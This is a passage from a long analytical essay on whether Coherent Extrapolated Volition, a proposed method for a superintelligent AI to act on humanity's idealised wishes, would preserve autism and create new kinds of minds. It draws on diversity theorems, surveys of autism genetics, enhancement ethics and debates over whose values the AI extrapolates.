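Ada is a much better solver than Ben, but a team of ten Adas still averages only 37.5, because they all get stuck at 30. If you instead choose each of the ten members by tossing a coin, with heads for an Ada and tails for a Ben, the team has a 99.8% chance of including both, and a team with both always reaches 40. If you toss the coin 1,000 times and keep the ten best solvers, you will almost certainly get ten Adas. In this sense the random team beats the team of the best solvers. By the theorem, the same thing happens with any pool that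 meets the conditions, provided the numbers are large enough.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), argued that this result is trivial because the assumptions guarantee that all the solvers together succeed and that copies of one solver sometimes fail. The assumptions also require copying people, which no employer can do. Ten copies of a house-painting algorithm would all paint the same wall, whereas ten human painters would divide up the work. She also found that the original theorem was false as stated, because it needs the condition that no two answers have the same value.

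Hong and Page also ran computer simulations, which are harder to dismiss. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated them with teams of nine searching for the highest of 2,000 points. Random teams averaged 94.82, teams of the best individuals averaged 92.53, and the random team won in 97.6% of 1,000 trials. However, the heights of neighbouring points were unrelated, so a solver who did well on one problem was just lucky and would probably do badly on the next. When the researchers gave neighbouring points similar heights, skill carried over between problems, and teams of experts usually beat more diverse ones.

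A later critique, *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), changes the assumptions in an attempt at a fairer comparison and derives the opposite theorem, that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes more cautiously that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models don't provide reliable evidence of when it does.

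For autism, the theorem's important assumption is that somebody can always make progress where others are stuck. Ben helps only because he can improve an answer of 30. If he got stuck wherever Ada did, he would add nothing, however different his mind was. So the theorem can't show that autistic people see what others miss, and we need evidence about autistic people to show that.

Anomaly and colleagues report some evidence of this kind, mainly from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen. Couples who score highly on systemising, the tendency to analyse and classify, are more likely to have children with autistic traits. Some genes that contribute to autism may also contribute to unusual ability in engineering and mathematics. If so, part of the benefit may come from relatives who aren't autistic, and parents who selected against autism could reduce the number of engineers without meaning to. An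 AI that understood the genes well enough might avoid this by separating the talent from the autism. Dean points out that most autistic people have no special gift for mathematics or music, though an ability to concentrate for long periods is apparently common.

Some advocates defend neurodiversity without appealing to particular talents, by comparing it with biodiversity, which an ecosystem needs to survive. Hughes points out that even if a system needs some variety, it doesn't follow that it needs every element it now has, or that more variety is always better. Anomaly and colleagues agree that there can be too much variety, because they think very different values could destroy the trust people need to cooperate.

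Many autistic people object to the whole approach. *We Need to Talk About Aspie Supremacists*, published by Thinking Person's Guide to Autism, argues that valuing people for their skills means looking down on those who don't have them. It notes that Hans Asperger, for whom the syndrome was named, admired and protected the autistic children he called "little professors" but apparently helped send other disabled children to their deaths. If CEV kept autism because some autistic people become engineers, that would give it no reason to keep people like James.

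The usefulness argument has another weakness here, because CEV assumes a superintelligent AI. Once such an AI exists, nobody will need autistic engineers for good bridges. Informed people who wanted autism to continue for the sake of technology would therefore probably no longer have that reason by the time CEV was carried out. Unusual people might still help others see what is worth wanting, and some people would not choose to leave that to a machine.

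### What would people learn by knowing more?

People who dislike the company of autistic people may be misjudging them. Psychologists have often described autism as a difficulty in understanding other people. Damian Milton thinks the difficulty is mutual, because autistic and non-autistic people experience the world so differently, and calls this the double empathy problem. But when non-autistic people misread an autistic person, they tend to blame that person.

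One set of experiments supports the part of this claim about the majority. *The role of interpersonal synchrony in forming impressions* describes how Noah Sasson and colleagues had non-autistic people rate autistic and non-autistic adults in a mock audition for a television show. The raters saw or heard the adults in recordings, silent videos and still pictures, or read transcripts of what they said. They rated the autistic adults less favourably in every format except the transcripts, so they apparently objected to how the autistic adults looked and sounded rather than to what they said.

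Some of this dislike is associated with prejudice. *Negative first impression judgements of autistic children by non-autistic adults* found that adults who expressed more stigma towards autism also judged autistic people more harshly. It also describes a study of schoolchildren in which older children expressed fewer negative attitudes than younger ones, but children of all ages were quicker to choose to avoid an autistic child than to approach one.

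Teaching adults about autism has a similar effect. *Greater Social Interest Between Autistic and Non-autistic Conversation Partners* describes an experiment in which people who watched a short training video about autism expressed less stigma and more interest in meeting autistic people than those who had general mental health training or none. They did no better on a test of implicit bias, which measures automatic associations. In a later experiment, non-autistic adults either watched a 25-minute video with facts about autism and accounts by autistic adults or had no training, and then talked with an autistic stranger for five minutes. Pairs in which the non-autistic person had seen the video showed more social interest in each other, though such a short conversation can't show whether that interest would last.

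*Should We Continue to Tell Autistic People that Their Brains are Different?* gives a less optimistic account of training. It says that training often improves people's estimates of autistic people's abilities but not their intention to interact with them, and that contact with autistic people predicts acceptance better than knowledge does. If so, CEV's clause about growing up further together may do more for autism than its clause about knowing more, provided the AI models a society in which autistic and non-autistic people meet.

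CEV might also handle the remaining bias better than a training course. A man who believes that autistic people deserve the same welcome as anyone else may still feel uneasy when one sits beside him. If he wishes he didn't, the AI could leave the unease out when extrapolating his wishes, as it does with Fred's hatred.

However, someone can come to like autistic people without wanting more of them to be born. The video also showed only autistic adults who can describe their lives on film, and they are not the ones with the greatest difficulties. Somebody who knew everything would also know what it is like for a child to hit his head against a wall every night, and for his parents to hear it. More knowledge would probably make people more favourable to lives like Ruth's, but it could also strengthen their wish to prevent the most painful lives.

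### What parents and autistic people say now

Recent surveys show a good deal of worry about selection, but they give little evidence of how many parents would use it. In the Swedish survey, conducted in 2020 and published in 2026, 67.1% of 871 parents of autistic children were worried to a large or very large extent that genetic research would lead to selection against autistic fetuses. Among 213 autistic respondents, 61.1% were equally worried about misuse of the research, yet about 70% were willing to take part in it.

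For *Exploring community perspectives on autism genetics research* (2025), De Wit, Zinkstok and colleagues asked members of a Dutch autism register why it mattered that autism is heritable. Only 6% of autistic adults chose family planning as a reason, compared with 8% of parents and 15% of the legal representatives of autistic adults with high support needs. That fits the idea that people are more interested in avoiding severe autism, but the 15% is 7 people, and some of them may only have wanted to be prepared. The paper also cites an earlier survey in which 49% of autistic adults opposed genetic testing for autism altogether.

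*Does genetic testing impact stigma in autism* reports a study that asked 42 parents with an autistic child more directly about pregnancy. More than half thought a prenatal test would help them prepare for a birth. Five said the result could affect their decisions about the pregnancy, because of stigma and the burden they expected on the child, the family and society. These parents all knew autism from raising an autistic child, so couples who have never met an autistic person might be more willing to select against autism.

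Even an accurate count of what couples would do today would be weak evidence about their extrapolated wishes. Some would be trying to avoid stigma that might not exist in a better society. They would also know very little about the child. Embryo screening for complex traits adds up the small effects of many genes, and *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* describes patients who wondered what the difference between the "best" and "worst" embryo would really be.

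A couple at a clinic also faces a different question from the one CEV would involve, because they are choosing one child and their choice has almost no effect on which kinds of people exist. Anomaly and colleagues give introversion as an example. Extraverts tend to be a little happier and to earn more, so most parents might choose an extraverted child, although a society also needs people who work well alone. *Stocking the Genetic Supermarket* makes the same argument more generally, about popular genes that affect thinking.

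Suppose 1,000 couples would each have an introverted child if they did nothing. Choosing an extravert is worth 5 points to a couple, but each missing introvert takes 0.01 points from every couple. A couple that chooses an extravert gains 5 and loses only 0.01 through its own choice. If all 1,000 do the same, each gains 5 and loses 10, so they all end up worse off even though each made the choice that was best for its own family.

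CEV could avoid this trap because it would be based on what people wanted for everybody. They might not think today's proportions are right. Anomaly and colleagues point out that natural selection did not optimize for human well-being, so there is no reason to think it produced the best mix. They would rather have a few simple rules for everyone than have officials decide which traits each family may choose. Yudkowsky similarly prefers simple background rules.

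A woman who tells a clinic that she doesn't want an autistic child might therefore still be one of the 26 people needed for autism to continue. She may be glad that autistic people exist and hope that other couples will have autistic children. The AI would have to work out what she would want once she realised that those couples were hoping the same about her.

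## Would informed people want kinds of minds that have never existed?

The woman at the clinic may want there to be autistic people because she knows one and likes him. Nobody has met anyone with a novel profile, so people who want new kinds of minds must have other reasons. How good those reasons are depends partly on how the minds would come about.

### Three ways to get a new kind of mind

A mind that can follow ten conversations at once could arise in three ways. An adult could alter her own brain until she could do it. Parents could choose or edit an embryo so that their child would grow up able to do it. Or somebody could build such a mind from scratch, perhaps in a computer.

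The case for letting adults change themselves follows most easily from CEV's formula, in which the AI extrapolates us as more like the people we wish we were. Many people wish they were wiser, calmer or cleverer. In Yudkowsky's example, a hunter-gatherer named Fred hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that Fred will learn there are no such beings, but that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger. Arguably, a human who could not hate would have a novel profile, so Fred already wants a kind of mind that nobody has.

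Most people's wishes for themselves are more modest. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, admits that each of us might want to be only slightly more intelligent or musical. But he thinks gifted people are usually keener to improve than others, and would be even if they were in solitary confinement and their gifts could bring them no money or praise. If so, people could still want a little more after each improvement. Someone whose memory became 10% better at each step would have a memory nearly 11 times as good after 25 steps, without ever having wanted a large improvement at once. Bostrom's evidence is mostly his own observation, and he concedes that some people may be gifted because they were unusually keen to begin with.

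Bostrom also cites a survey that shows how unreliable offhand answers can be. Only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64% said that living that long would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise, and giving up smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as a game and give whatever answer sounds wise. People might do the same if a pollster asked about new kinds of minds.

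The case for parents' choices is weaker. Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, generally support both adults' freedom to change themselves and parents' freedom to use technology when having children. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* calls these "morphological freedom" and "reproductive freedom". But a child, unlike an adult, cannot consent to being experimented on. The first child who could follow ten conversations at once would have no older person like her to ask for advice. She might not be able to say that her parents had harmed her, because a different choice might have led to a different child being born instead (the non-identity problem). Informed people could still be reluctant to make a child's whole life a test of a new kind of mind.

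Building new beings has the least support from the formula, because nobody alive would gain the new ability. In *Transhumanist Values* (2005), Bostrom imagines painlessly killing all six billion people then alive and replacing them with six billion similar ones. This would be terrible even though the new people were just as good. He concludes that existing people should have the chance to become posthuman, rather than be joined or replaced by a new population. But he allows that we might prefer future people to be posthuman if their lives would be more worthwhile.

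Ted Chu, a transhumanist writer, thinks humanity's purpose is to create "cosmic beings" that will carry evolution forward without us. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, replies that nobody has to adopt this purpose unless it serves values they already have. CEV is similarly based on what people value. If most people would support Chu's vision once they were well informed, the AI could act on it, but it would not separately consider whether the universe needs such beings.

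### Better minds and different minds

Some changes to a mind would give it more of an ability that people already have, and others would give it a different way of perceiving or valuing things. Bostrom defines a posthuman by degree, as a being whose healthy lifespan, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what anyone could now reach without new technology. A man who stayed healthy for 300 years would therefore be posthuman even if his mind were ordinary. A woman who could sense magnetic fields, but was otherwise ordinary, might have a novel cognitive profile without being posthuman.

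People have already made small changes of the second kind. In *Morphological freedom and the limits to transforming the body*, Sandberg describes Todd Huffman, who implanted a magnet in a fingertip. Huffman expected to feel static magnetic fields but was more sensitive to motors and live cables. He can tell a magnetic vibration from a mechanical one, and says the experience has changed how he thinks of objects. Sandberg calls this an "extension" rather than an enhancement. He points out that it is hard to improve on abilities evolution has already refined, but easy to exceed the human range of an ability humans never had. A new sense in a fingertip is hardly a new cognitive profile, but it suggests that some new profiles might be easier to create than a superb memory.

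In *Designer Psychologies* (2011), the futurist George Dvorsky imagines a future in which people choose how they perceive, feel and pay attention, and argues that they should try to be different and not just better. He thinks autism already shows that the usual kind of mind is not the only worthwhile one. The usual mind evolved for life in small tribes and copes badly with noise, crowds and concrete. We could try to redesign our surroundings, but we could also redesign our tastes so that we found beauty in numbers, dull tasks or a concrete slab. He accepts that someone with another kind of mind might see some of these changes as impairments.

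The rest of Dvorsky's list is mostly improvements: a happier mood, fewer errors in reasoning, stronger attachments and better morals. He concedes that all his examples are arguably within neurotypical experience. Some would even make people more alike, since minds would vary less if everyone became equally cheerful and stopped making the same mistakes. Most people who wish they were better want to be kinder, calmer and cleverer, so CEV could similarly help them all develop minds that nobody has today, yet leave the world with fewer kinds of minds than before.

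Linnell, in *This Machine Kills Ableism*, asks why people who value neurodiversity should limit themselves to the diversity they were born with. Linnell wants autistic people to be free to become neurotypical, and neurotypical people to be free to become autistic. If Ruth's way of thinking is valuable because of how she sees a coastline, it shouldn't matter whether it came from her genes or from surgery. One could answer that autistic people already have lives and friendships to protect, while people with new kinds of minds don't exist yet. That is a reason to give autistic people priority, but not to reject new kinds of minds.

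Linnell's argument is mainly about freedom, though, and it gives no reason to object to a world in which everyone was free to change and nobody did. The same is true of Sandberg's *Morphological Freedom* (2013), which defends a right to modify one's own body. Sandberg derives this right from the rights to life and to seek happiness, which would mean little to someone who did not control her own body. He also argues that freedom of thought includes freedom to change the brain, because thinking depends on the brain. Under the right he defends, others may not stop you from turning your skin green, but they don't have to help you. Applied to CEV, his argument is a case for permitting new kinds of minds, not for promoting them.

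Sandberg limits his argument to informed, consenting adults. He leaves aside embryos and deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems as difficult cases. A person who wanted to value things in a wholly new way would probably have to change those systems, so his argument supports Huffman's magnet much more clearly than it supports a new emotion.

Sandberg expects this freedom to increase diversity, because whenever a new way to change oneself appears, some people will try it despite the risks and others will refuse it to remain distinctive. The example of the 1,000 couples, who each chose an extraverted child and together left society short of introverts, suggests that it could reduce diversity instead. Both effects are possible at once, so the same freedom could add dozens of new kinds of minds while removing some old ones. A new kind of mind needs only a few enthusiasts, whereas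 autism could disappear if too many parents selected against it, even if most people were fond of it.

### Values that we cannot yet appreciate

Freedom is one reason to let people become new kinds of minds. Another is that such minds may have valuable thoughts and feelings that humans cannot have. Bostrom argues that human thoughts and feelings are probably a tiny part of what is possible. A chimpanzee cannot understand human philosophy or ambition, and we may be equally unable to understand what a posthuman would care about. In his later essay, Bostrom suggests that there could be emotions that our brains cannot produce but that we would value if we had them. He compares us to children who cannot see why adults care so much about romantic love.

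Bostrom argues that people could want emotions no human has ever felt without giving up their present values for alien ones. He draws on the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it after becoming perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. A new emotion could pass this test, so it could already be one of your values even though you have never thought of it. The test is close to CEV's clauses about knowing more and thinking faster.

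The philosopher Andrés Vaccari argues in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?* that something unknown cannot be a reason to act. I can decide to try kite-surfing without knowing what it is like, because I know it is fairly safe and I enjoy taking risks. If I cannot conceive of what is good about a posthuman life, I have no comparable reason to want one. Vaccari concludes that posthumanity should carry no weight in debates about enhancement.

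His objection works well against people who recommend posthuman life today for the sake of goods they can't describe. It is weaker against CEV, because the AI would work out what people would want after they had learned much more, and by then they might know what the goods were. But to acquaint someone with a new emotion, the AI would have to model her with a brain that could feel it. This raises Sobel's doubt again about whether an adviser who has changed that much can still speak for the person she advises.

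Bostrom also claims only that some posthuman ways of life would be very good. He grants that others would be wretched, just as some human lives are. If a great many minds are possible, a great many of them are probably bad, and people would need some way to tell the good ones from the bad before creating them. Sandberg recommends experiments in which volunteers try a change and record what happens, so that more cautious people can learn from the results. This works best for adults who change themselves in small, reversible steps.

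### What could go wrong

The philosopher Nicholas Agar supports improvements that keep people within or near the present human range. He thinks that if we fully understood what it would mean to go far beyond that range, we would prefer to stay much as we are. For example, people who no longer aged might become terrified of accidents, or lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love. Blackford doubts this. He says that dissatisfaction with human limits may be part of human nature, and that valuing what humans value does not commit anyone to remaining human.

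Yudkowsky's later writing falls between the two. In 2008 and 2009 he wrote a series of essays on "fun theory", which asks what would make a very long life with advanced technology worth living. He thinks new emotions could be a desirable part of such a life, but that people should add them slowly and with help from a superintelligence. The parts of the human brain evolved to work together, so changing one can upset the rest. Each change also takes the brain further from the conditions it evolved for, so a second improvement may fail even if the first succeeded.

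His warning about minds that cannot be bored also applies to people who redesign themselves. If a man removed his own boredom to enjoy his work more, he would see nothing to correct, even though his friends might think the result was a disaster. People usually realize they have made a mistake because it hurts, but a change to someone's values can remove the part of them that would have noticed. If everyone made the same change at once, there would be no unchanged people to object.

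A further danger is that the interests of built minds would conflict with ours. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out that minds running on computers could copy themselves very quickly. A single mind that doubled its numbers every day would outnumber 8 billion people after 33 days, and if each copy had a vote, the copies would control every election. They also think some digital minds might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. A rule that gave resources to whoever benefited most would then leave humans with almost nothing. They suggest that a compromise might satisfy nearly everyone, because in a rich enough future humans could live very well on a ten-thousandth of the total. But people would need to agree on such terms before creating the new minds, while they still had the power to insist on them.

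Some conflicts might arise even if everyone had plenty. Blackford worries that humans and posthumans might not feel the spontaneous sympathy for each other that most humans feel now, and that cooperation could break down as a result. Autistic and non-autistic people already misread each other, although they share nearly all their mental machinery. People with different kinds of emotions might misread each other much more.

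Blackford also considers how anyone could sensibly decide to change so much. People often make choices that will alter their values, such as having a child or joining the army, but they can first watch others who have done the same. He borrows a contrast from the philosopher Agnes Callard. A student who trains as a doctor has a fair idea of what she will become, while a young American who goes to Europe to "find herself" does not. The first people to radically alter their own minds would be more like the traveller, but with far more at stake. Blackford therefore recommends starting with moderate enhancements, pausing regularly to review the results, and making the worst possible outcome as mild as we can by our current values.

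He doesn't want today's values to be permanent. If our ancestors had foreseen how attitudes to sex would change, they might have prevented changes that most of us now welcome. Yudkowsky makes a similar point by imagining an American from 1800 who sees the America of 2000. Even most abolitionists of that time would have recoiled from marriages between black and white people. Yudkowsky expects something about the far future to horrify us however well things go. If he is right, people's horror at a new kind of mind is poor evidence that the mind would be bad, though it isn't evidence that the mind would be good either.

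An AI capable of running CEV might supply some of the missing experience. It could predict how the first hundred volunteers would fare and describe their lives to everyone else, including the ones that went badly. People would know much more than Callard's traveller does, although they would be relying on the AI's predictions instead of an account from someone who had lived such a life.

### Gradually, or never?

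Suppose we change Yudkowsky's cheesecake example so that our distant future selves have an 80% chance of prizing a mind with an emotion that nobody has today, for reasons we cannot follow. Creating the mind gains 100 points if they value it and loses 10 points if they don't. The expected gain is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 10, or 78 points, which looks like an excellent reason to create it.

Yudkowsky does not want the AI to reason in this way. The 80% is the chance that our distant selves would value such minds, not the chance that they would be right to. We can't follow their reasons, so we can't check whether they had discovered something or merely drifted into an odd taste over thousands of years. The bias towards "no" therefore applies in full, so reasons beyond our understanding can easily stop a new kind of mind from being created but are hardly ever enough to justify creating one.

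If people never changed, minds whose appeal we cannot understand would almost never arise. But Yudkowsky measures distance from people as they are, and people can change. He remarks that if people routinely altered their own minds, we would probably think of Fred's later horror at his plan to kill Steve as no more distant than his regret at choosing the wrong box. A wish that is incomprehensible today might seem ordinary to people who had already changed a little.

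Suppose we could score minds by how strange they are. People today score 0, and anyone can understand the appeal of minds up to 10 points stranger than their own. The mind with the new emotion scores 35, so nobody today can see the point of it. But some people want to change by 10 points, and they do. They can then understand minds that score 20, and some of them choose to become like that. Some of that group go on to 30, where they can easily see the appeal of a mind at 35. Each group understood the choice it made, and the AI never had to act on a reason that nobody could follow. Parents treat children in much the same way. They let a seven-year-old grow up, but they don't push him into romance on the grounds that he will value it at age 20.

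The rule therefore allows some new kinds of minds to arrive gradually, but it may exclude others for good. Some have no halfway stage that anyone would want. For example, people might love following ten conversations at once, but few would get there if following four was confusing. A new emotion might have no weaker form that people could try first. Our distant selves might also veto one of the steps. Even without a veto, people who changed a little at a time might change in a different direction, so the mind at 35 would never exist.

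The rule limits what the AI brings about, so it wouldn't stop people from changing their own brains. Early volunteers would need only permission and the means, and a profile could spread without CEV ever promoting it. The rule is a much greater obstacle to building new beings from scratch, because someone would have to make the whole jump from 0 to 35 on another mind's behalf.

Yudkowsky can imagine turning the world over to a volition he finds incomprehensible, if there is a comprehensible reason to do so. People might decide to trust their wiser selves about new emotions, as a patient trusts a surgeon whose methods she could not explain. That could allow faster change, but he advises humanity to take it slowly after superintelligence arrives.

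### Would the idealised people want others like themselves?

The idealised people would not necessarily want the world to be full of minds like theirs, even though they are unlike anyone alive.

The extrapolated people may be good judges of what being clever is like, since the formula makes them clever. It doesn't give them a magnetic sense or a new emotion, so they would know much less from experience about minds that are different in kind. Even their enthusiasm for cleverness might mislead us. The vampires in Paul's thought experiment all recommend becoming a vampire, and people the AI had made brilliant might recommend brilliance for the same reason.

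Informed people might also not recommend new kinds of minds. The AI gives the idealised Fred extra neurons so that he can answer a hard question well, but he need not want the real Fred to have them too. With his new brain, he might find the old songs boring and have little left to say to his friends. He could then advise the AI to help the real Fred get rid of his hatred, as Fred had always hoped to, and otherwise leave his brain alone.

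## How does the choice of whose values are extrapolated change the answer?

The AI takes account of the idealised Fred's advice because the real Fred is in the extrapolation base. If the base contained other people, the same rules could lead to a different future. The designers have to choose the first base themselves, because the AI can't work anything out without somebody's volitions. Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that designers cannot avoid this ethical decision, and that the usual choice leaves out most of the beings it will affect.

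### Everyone alive

Yudkowsky would include every human alive at the time, mainly to give people less reason to fight over the AI. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. They consider what to advise an atheist American who is building one. The American would never agree to extrapolate only Muslims' values, so the best they can do is advise him to extrapolate everyone's. Yudkowsky thinks the programmers should follow the same advice, and he tries to follow it too.

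Arbital makes a similar argument with an example that doesn't involve terrorists. Alice might like the AI to follow her extrapolated volition and ignore Bob's. Carol has no reason to support this unless she expects Alice's volition to match her own, and even then she would do better to ask to be included in the base.

"Everyone alive" is also a simple boundary. It includes very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, even though they could not object if the designers left them out. They will live in the resulting future, and their relatives might take offence if they were excluded. Yudkowsky expects the people inside the boundary to correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

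A commenter on the Arbital page disputes that this boundary stands out from the others. A rich woman might want the AI to weight people by their present influence, an old-fashioned man might want to include everyone who has ever lived, and a mother of many children might speak up for future generations. The commenter argues that if the aim is to prevent a fight, the obvious plan is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weights would take influence away from almost every researcher, investor and regulator. A richer future would not end the conflict either, because many people care about what happens in the wider world as well as in their own lives.

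The comment is convincing about what powerful people would accept, but that doesn't make unequal weights fairer. If the AI weighted people by their present influence, James would get almost no weight, and a billionaire who wanted a world of identical minds could outweigh a whole town.

The 1,000-person example used everyone alive as its base. CEV prevented the novel profile, left the minority profile alone, and promoted neither.

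### How many of them are autistic?

The example assumed that 10 of the 1,000 people were autistic. The World Health Organization estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide were autistic in 2021, or about 8 in 1,000. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported a rate of 1 in 31, or about 32 in 1,000, among eight-year-olds in the American communities it monitored in 2022.

The WHO figure covers all ages and countries. It includes adults who grew up when doctors seldom diagnosed autism, and it relies on statistical modelling where good surveys are lacking. The CDC counts children whose medical or school records identify them as autistic, in a country where screening starts early and the definition of autism is broad. Even among the CDC's sites, the rate ranged from about 1 in 103 in Laredo, Texas, to 1 in 19 in California. Some of that gap could be real, but much of it probably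 comes from differences in how thoroughly each community looks for autism.

The number of people counted as autistic matters for the forecast, because a minority profile needed 36 firm supporters to escape a ban. If 8 people are autistic and all of them firmly want autism to continue, 28 others must firmly want it too. If 32 are autistic, only 4 others are needed. The AI would not have to settle who counts as autistic, because everyone would be in the base, diagnosed or not, and it would weigh each person's wish in the same way.

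### The people who build it

The designers could instead extrapolate the values of only the people who contributed to the project. Contributors could still care about everybody else, and they might reasonably fear what everybody else would choose. Extrapolating fewer people would also be easier. One forum user proposed including only winners of the science Nobel Prizes, pointing out that scanning billions of brains may be impossibly difficult and that a small group of similar people would have less muddled and less divided wishes.

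Others replied that great scientists are not especially good people, and that CEV already makes everyone cleverer. One worried that such a group would have similar backgrounds, similar brains and large egos. That similarity is the main danger to cognitive variety, because a small group may include nobody who firmly wants a particular cognitive profile to continue.

People who build AI may not have thought much about the matter. Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues (2025), in *I Hadn't Thought About That*, interviewed and surveyed 16 people in the United States who research, design or build human-like systems such as chatbots and robots. Nearly all of them had overlooked what their work might lead users and other developers to conclude about how people ought to communicate. Some treated neurotypical behaviour as what distinguishes a human from a bot. Sixteen people are too few to represent an industry,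 and their present views are not their extrapolated volitions. If many autistic people are drawn to this work, as some forum contributors thought, AI developers might even be unusually fond of autism.

The table shows the minority profile again for two imaginary groups of 1,000 contributors. In the first, nobody firmly supports the profile, and 600 people have the same mild, muddled wish as before for it to be gone. In the second, 400 people firmly support it and 400 have that mild, muddled wish. The rest of each group is indifferent.

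| | No firm supporters | 400 firm supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Weight against | 600 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 60 | 400 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 40 |
| Weight in favour | 0 | 400 × 1 = 400 |
| Margin | 60 against | 360 in favour |
| Does CEV prevent it? (needs 25 against) | Yes | No |
| Does CEV promote it? (needs 300 in favour) | No | Yes |

So one group of contributors would end the profile and the other would have CEV create more people with it, although the rules are the same. (If a ban on autism counts as steering humanity into a narrow slice of the future, and so needs a margin of 300, the first group could not impose one.)

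A novel profile could benefit in the same way. With 400 firm supporters and 400 people with a mild but unmuddled fear of it, the margin would be 320, which is enough for promotion. People who choose to work on superintelligence may well be more enthusiastic than average about new kinds of minds. If the AI weighted contributors by how much they had contributed, a single funder who paid for 40% of the project could supply all of that support alone.

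### The check and the fallback

Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate only the contributors' volitions, but he would give their extrapolated volitions a veto over what everyone's combined volitions choose. In Arbital's version, those who contributed more have more weight. The contributors cannot amend the result, because that would let them rewrite the future to suit themselves. They may reject a future only if they judge it too horrible to allow, not to hold out for a better one.

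That gives a minority profile little protection. A contributor with an autistic daughter might think a ban on autistic births was seriously wrong, but still accept a future that included one if it also ended disease and poverty. She would be much more likely to reject a future in which most people owned artificial minds as slaves, which is the case Yudkowsky had in mind.

If the contributors use their veto, the AI runs the fallback, which leaves out the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if they had the power. Yudkowsky sees poetic justice in this, because someone who thinks it is fine to ignore other people has little reason to object to being ignored.

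This rule would most obviously apply to a psychopath who still cared about nobody after idealisation, although nobody knows how many would remain like that. Because it applies to parts of volitions, it would also affect the 90% of humanity who have the offending part in the slavery case. A neurotypical father who was kind to his children and wanted artificial slaves would lose only his wishes about the slaves.

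The rule should not apply to Ruth, who misses hints, because it concerns what she would do with power once she knew what other people felt. But somebody has to teach the AI what caring looks like, and they could get this wrong. Rizvi and colleagues describe research on hiring software that can mistake a lack of eye contact for a lack of confidence. An AI with a detailed model of Ruth's mind would not need to watch her eyes, but it could make a similar error if its makers defined concern by the way neurotypical people feel it.

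The rule also wouldn't exclude a man who would use unlimited power to cure every autistic person against their will, as long as he did it out of concern for them. It removes indifference to others, and many people who would like to see autism end are not indifferent.

In 2004, Yudkowsky suggested other fallbacks. One was to extrapolate an "idealized generic human", perhaps with a push towards altruism. A generic human would presumably have the common profile, so that base would include no minority profiles. Another was to extrapolate an imaginary civilisation of genetically diverse and very nice people. That would include some minority profiles, but the designers would choose which ones and decide who counted as nice. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, because a programmer who works through 16 bases until he likes the result has in effect chosen it himself.

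### People who cannot state their wishes

James and every six-month-old infant are in the extrapolation base, but being included is worth less to someone who has no view about which minds should exist. James would have no such view unless the AI changed him enormously.

Letting James's brother Matthew speak for him would count Matthew's views twice, because Matthew is already in the base. It would also replace James's missing opinion with the opinion of someone who would cure him.

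Yudkowsky's collective procedure counts other people's wishes about James even if James has no corresponding wish. He defends this with the example of people with Alzheimer's disease or brain damage, who might lack the complexity to want what the rest of us would call a rescue if they were extrapolated alone. But a procedure that counts a family's wish to restore a grandmother's memory also gives the majority some power over James.

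In the 1,000-person example, a few people without a view make little difference to the total. If 3 of the 10 autistic people have no view, the number of firm supporters falls from 100 to 97. The effect would be greater if the AI treated severe autism as a separate profile, which it might do once it could predict which embryos would develop the condition. Then perhaps nobody with that profile would have a view on whether it should continue, and all 36 supporters needed would have to be people without it.

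### The dead

There is a reasonable case for including the dead. Some of them helped bring the project about, such as I. J. Good, who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. The values of the dead would also be far less alien than an animal's. Arbital replies that the dead cannot withdraw their support or complain about being left out, and that the living can add them later if they think it right. It makes an exception for cryonics patients, whose bodies are kept frozen, if anyone will be able to revive them.

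Including the dead would also be difficult in practice, because the AI could examine a living person's brain but would know almost nothing about most of the dead. For example, it might have to guess what a medieval mother who believed her silent son was a fairy changeling would have concluded about him once she learned he was not. Her volition would have a lot of spread, and under the 2004 rules spread weakens a "yes" more than a "no".

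The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one. Suppose we add 10,000 of them to the 1,000 living people, and the AI cannot work out what any of them would want about minds. If the thresholds grow in proportion to the base, preventing something takes a margin of 275 instead of 25. The margin of 40 in favour of the minority profile is then too small to protect it from removal, and the margin of 30 against the novel profile is too small to ban it. CEV would leave both to individual choice. This would make new kinds of minds more likely, but autism might become rarer because parents could select against it. If the thresholds stayed at 25 and 300, adding the dead would change nothing. Yudkowsky's rules do not specify whether the thresholds should grow with the base.

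### All sentient beings

Moret would include every sentient being in the extrapolation, meaning anything that can have good or bad experiences, and would give the benefit of the doubt to any creature or machine with more than a negligible chance of being sentient. He argues that under CEV, the fate of animals and digital minds would depend on how much humans came to care about them. He compares this to an AI company that extrapolated only the values of its chief executive, or only those of men. Those people might come to care about everyone equally, but the rest of us would not want to take the risk.

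Moret thinks digital minds are at greater risk. Humans already cause animals immense suffering on farms for the slight pleasure of eating them, and digital minds could be easy to copy, while people might not notice their suffering. An AI that followed only human wishes could therefore allow more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. If the extrapolation base included the victims, their own volitions would count against that suffering.

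Arbital gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation. First, we could be wrong to think they matter morally, and if we are right, our own extrapolated volitions will protect them. Second, extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, such as becoming "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals. Third, people who don't care about animals may think it unfair if the designers build concern for animals into the AI from the start. Those who do care can use some of their own influence to protect animals.

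Moret answers that ignoring powerless animals is no fairer than ignoring powerless humans, whom Arbital includes. If some animals have cruel wishes, he expects the wishes of their many victims to outweigh them. To the argument that including only humans is simpler, he replies that extrapolating one person would be simpler still.

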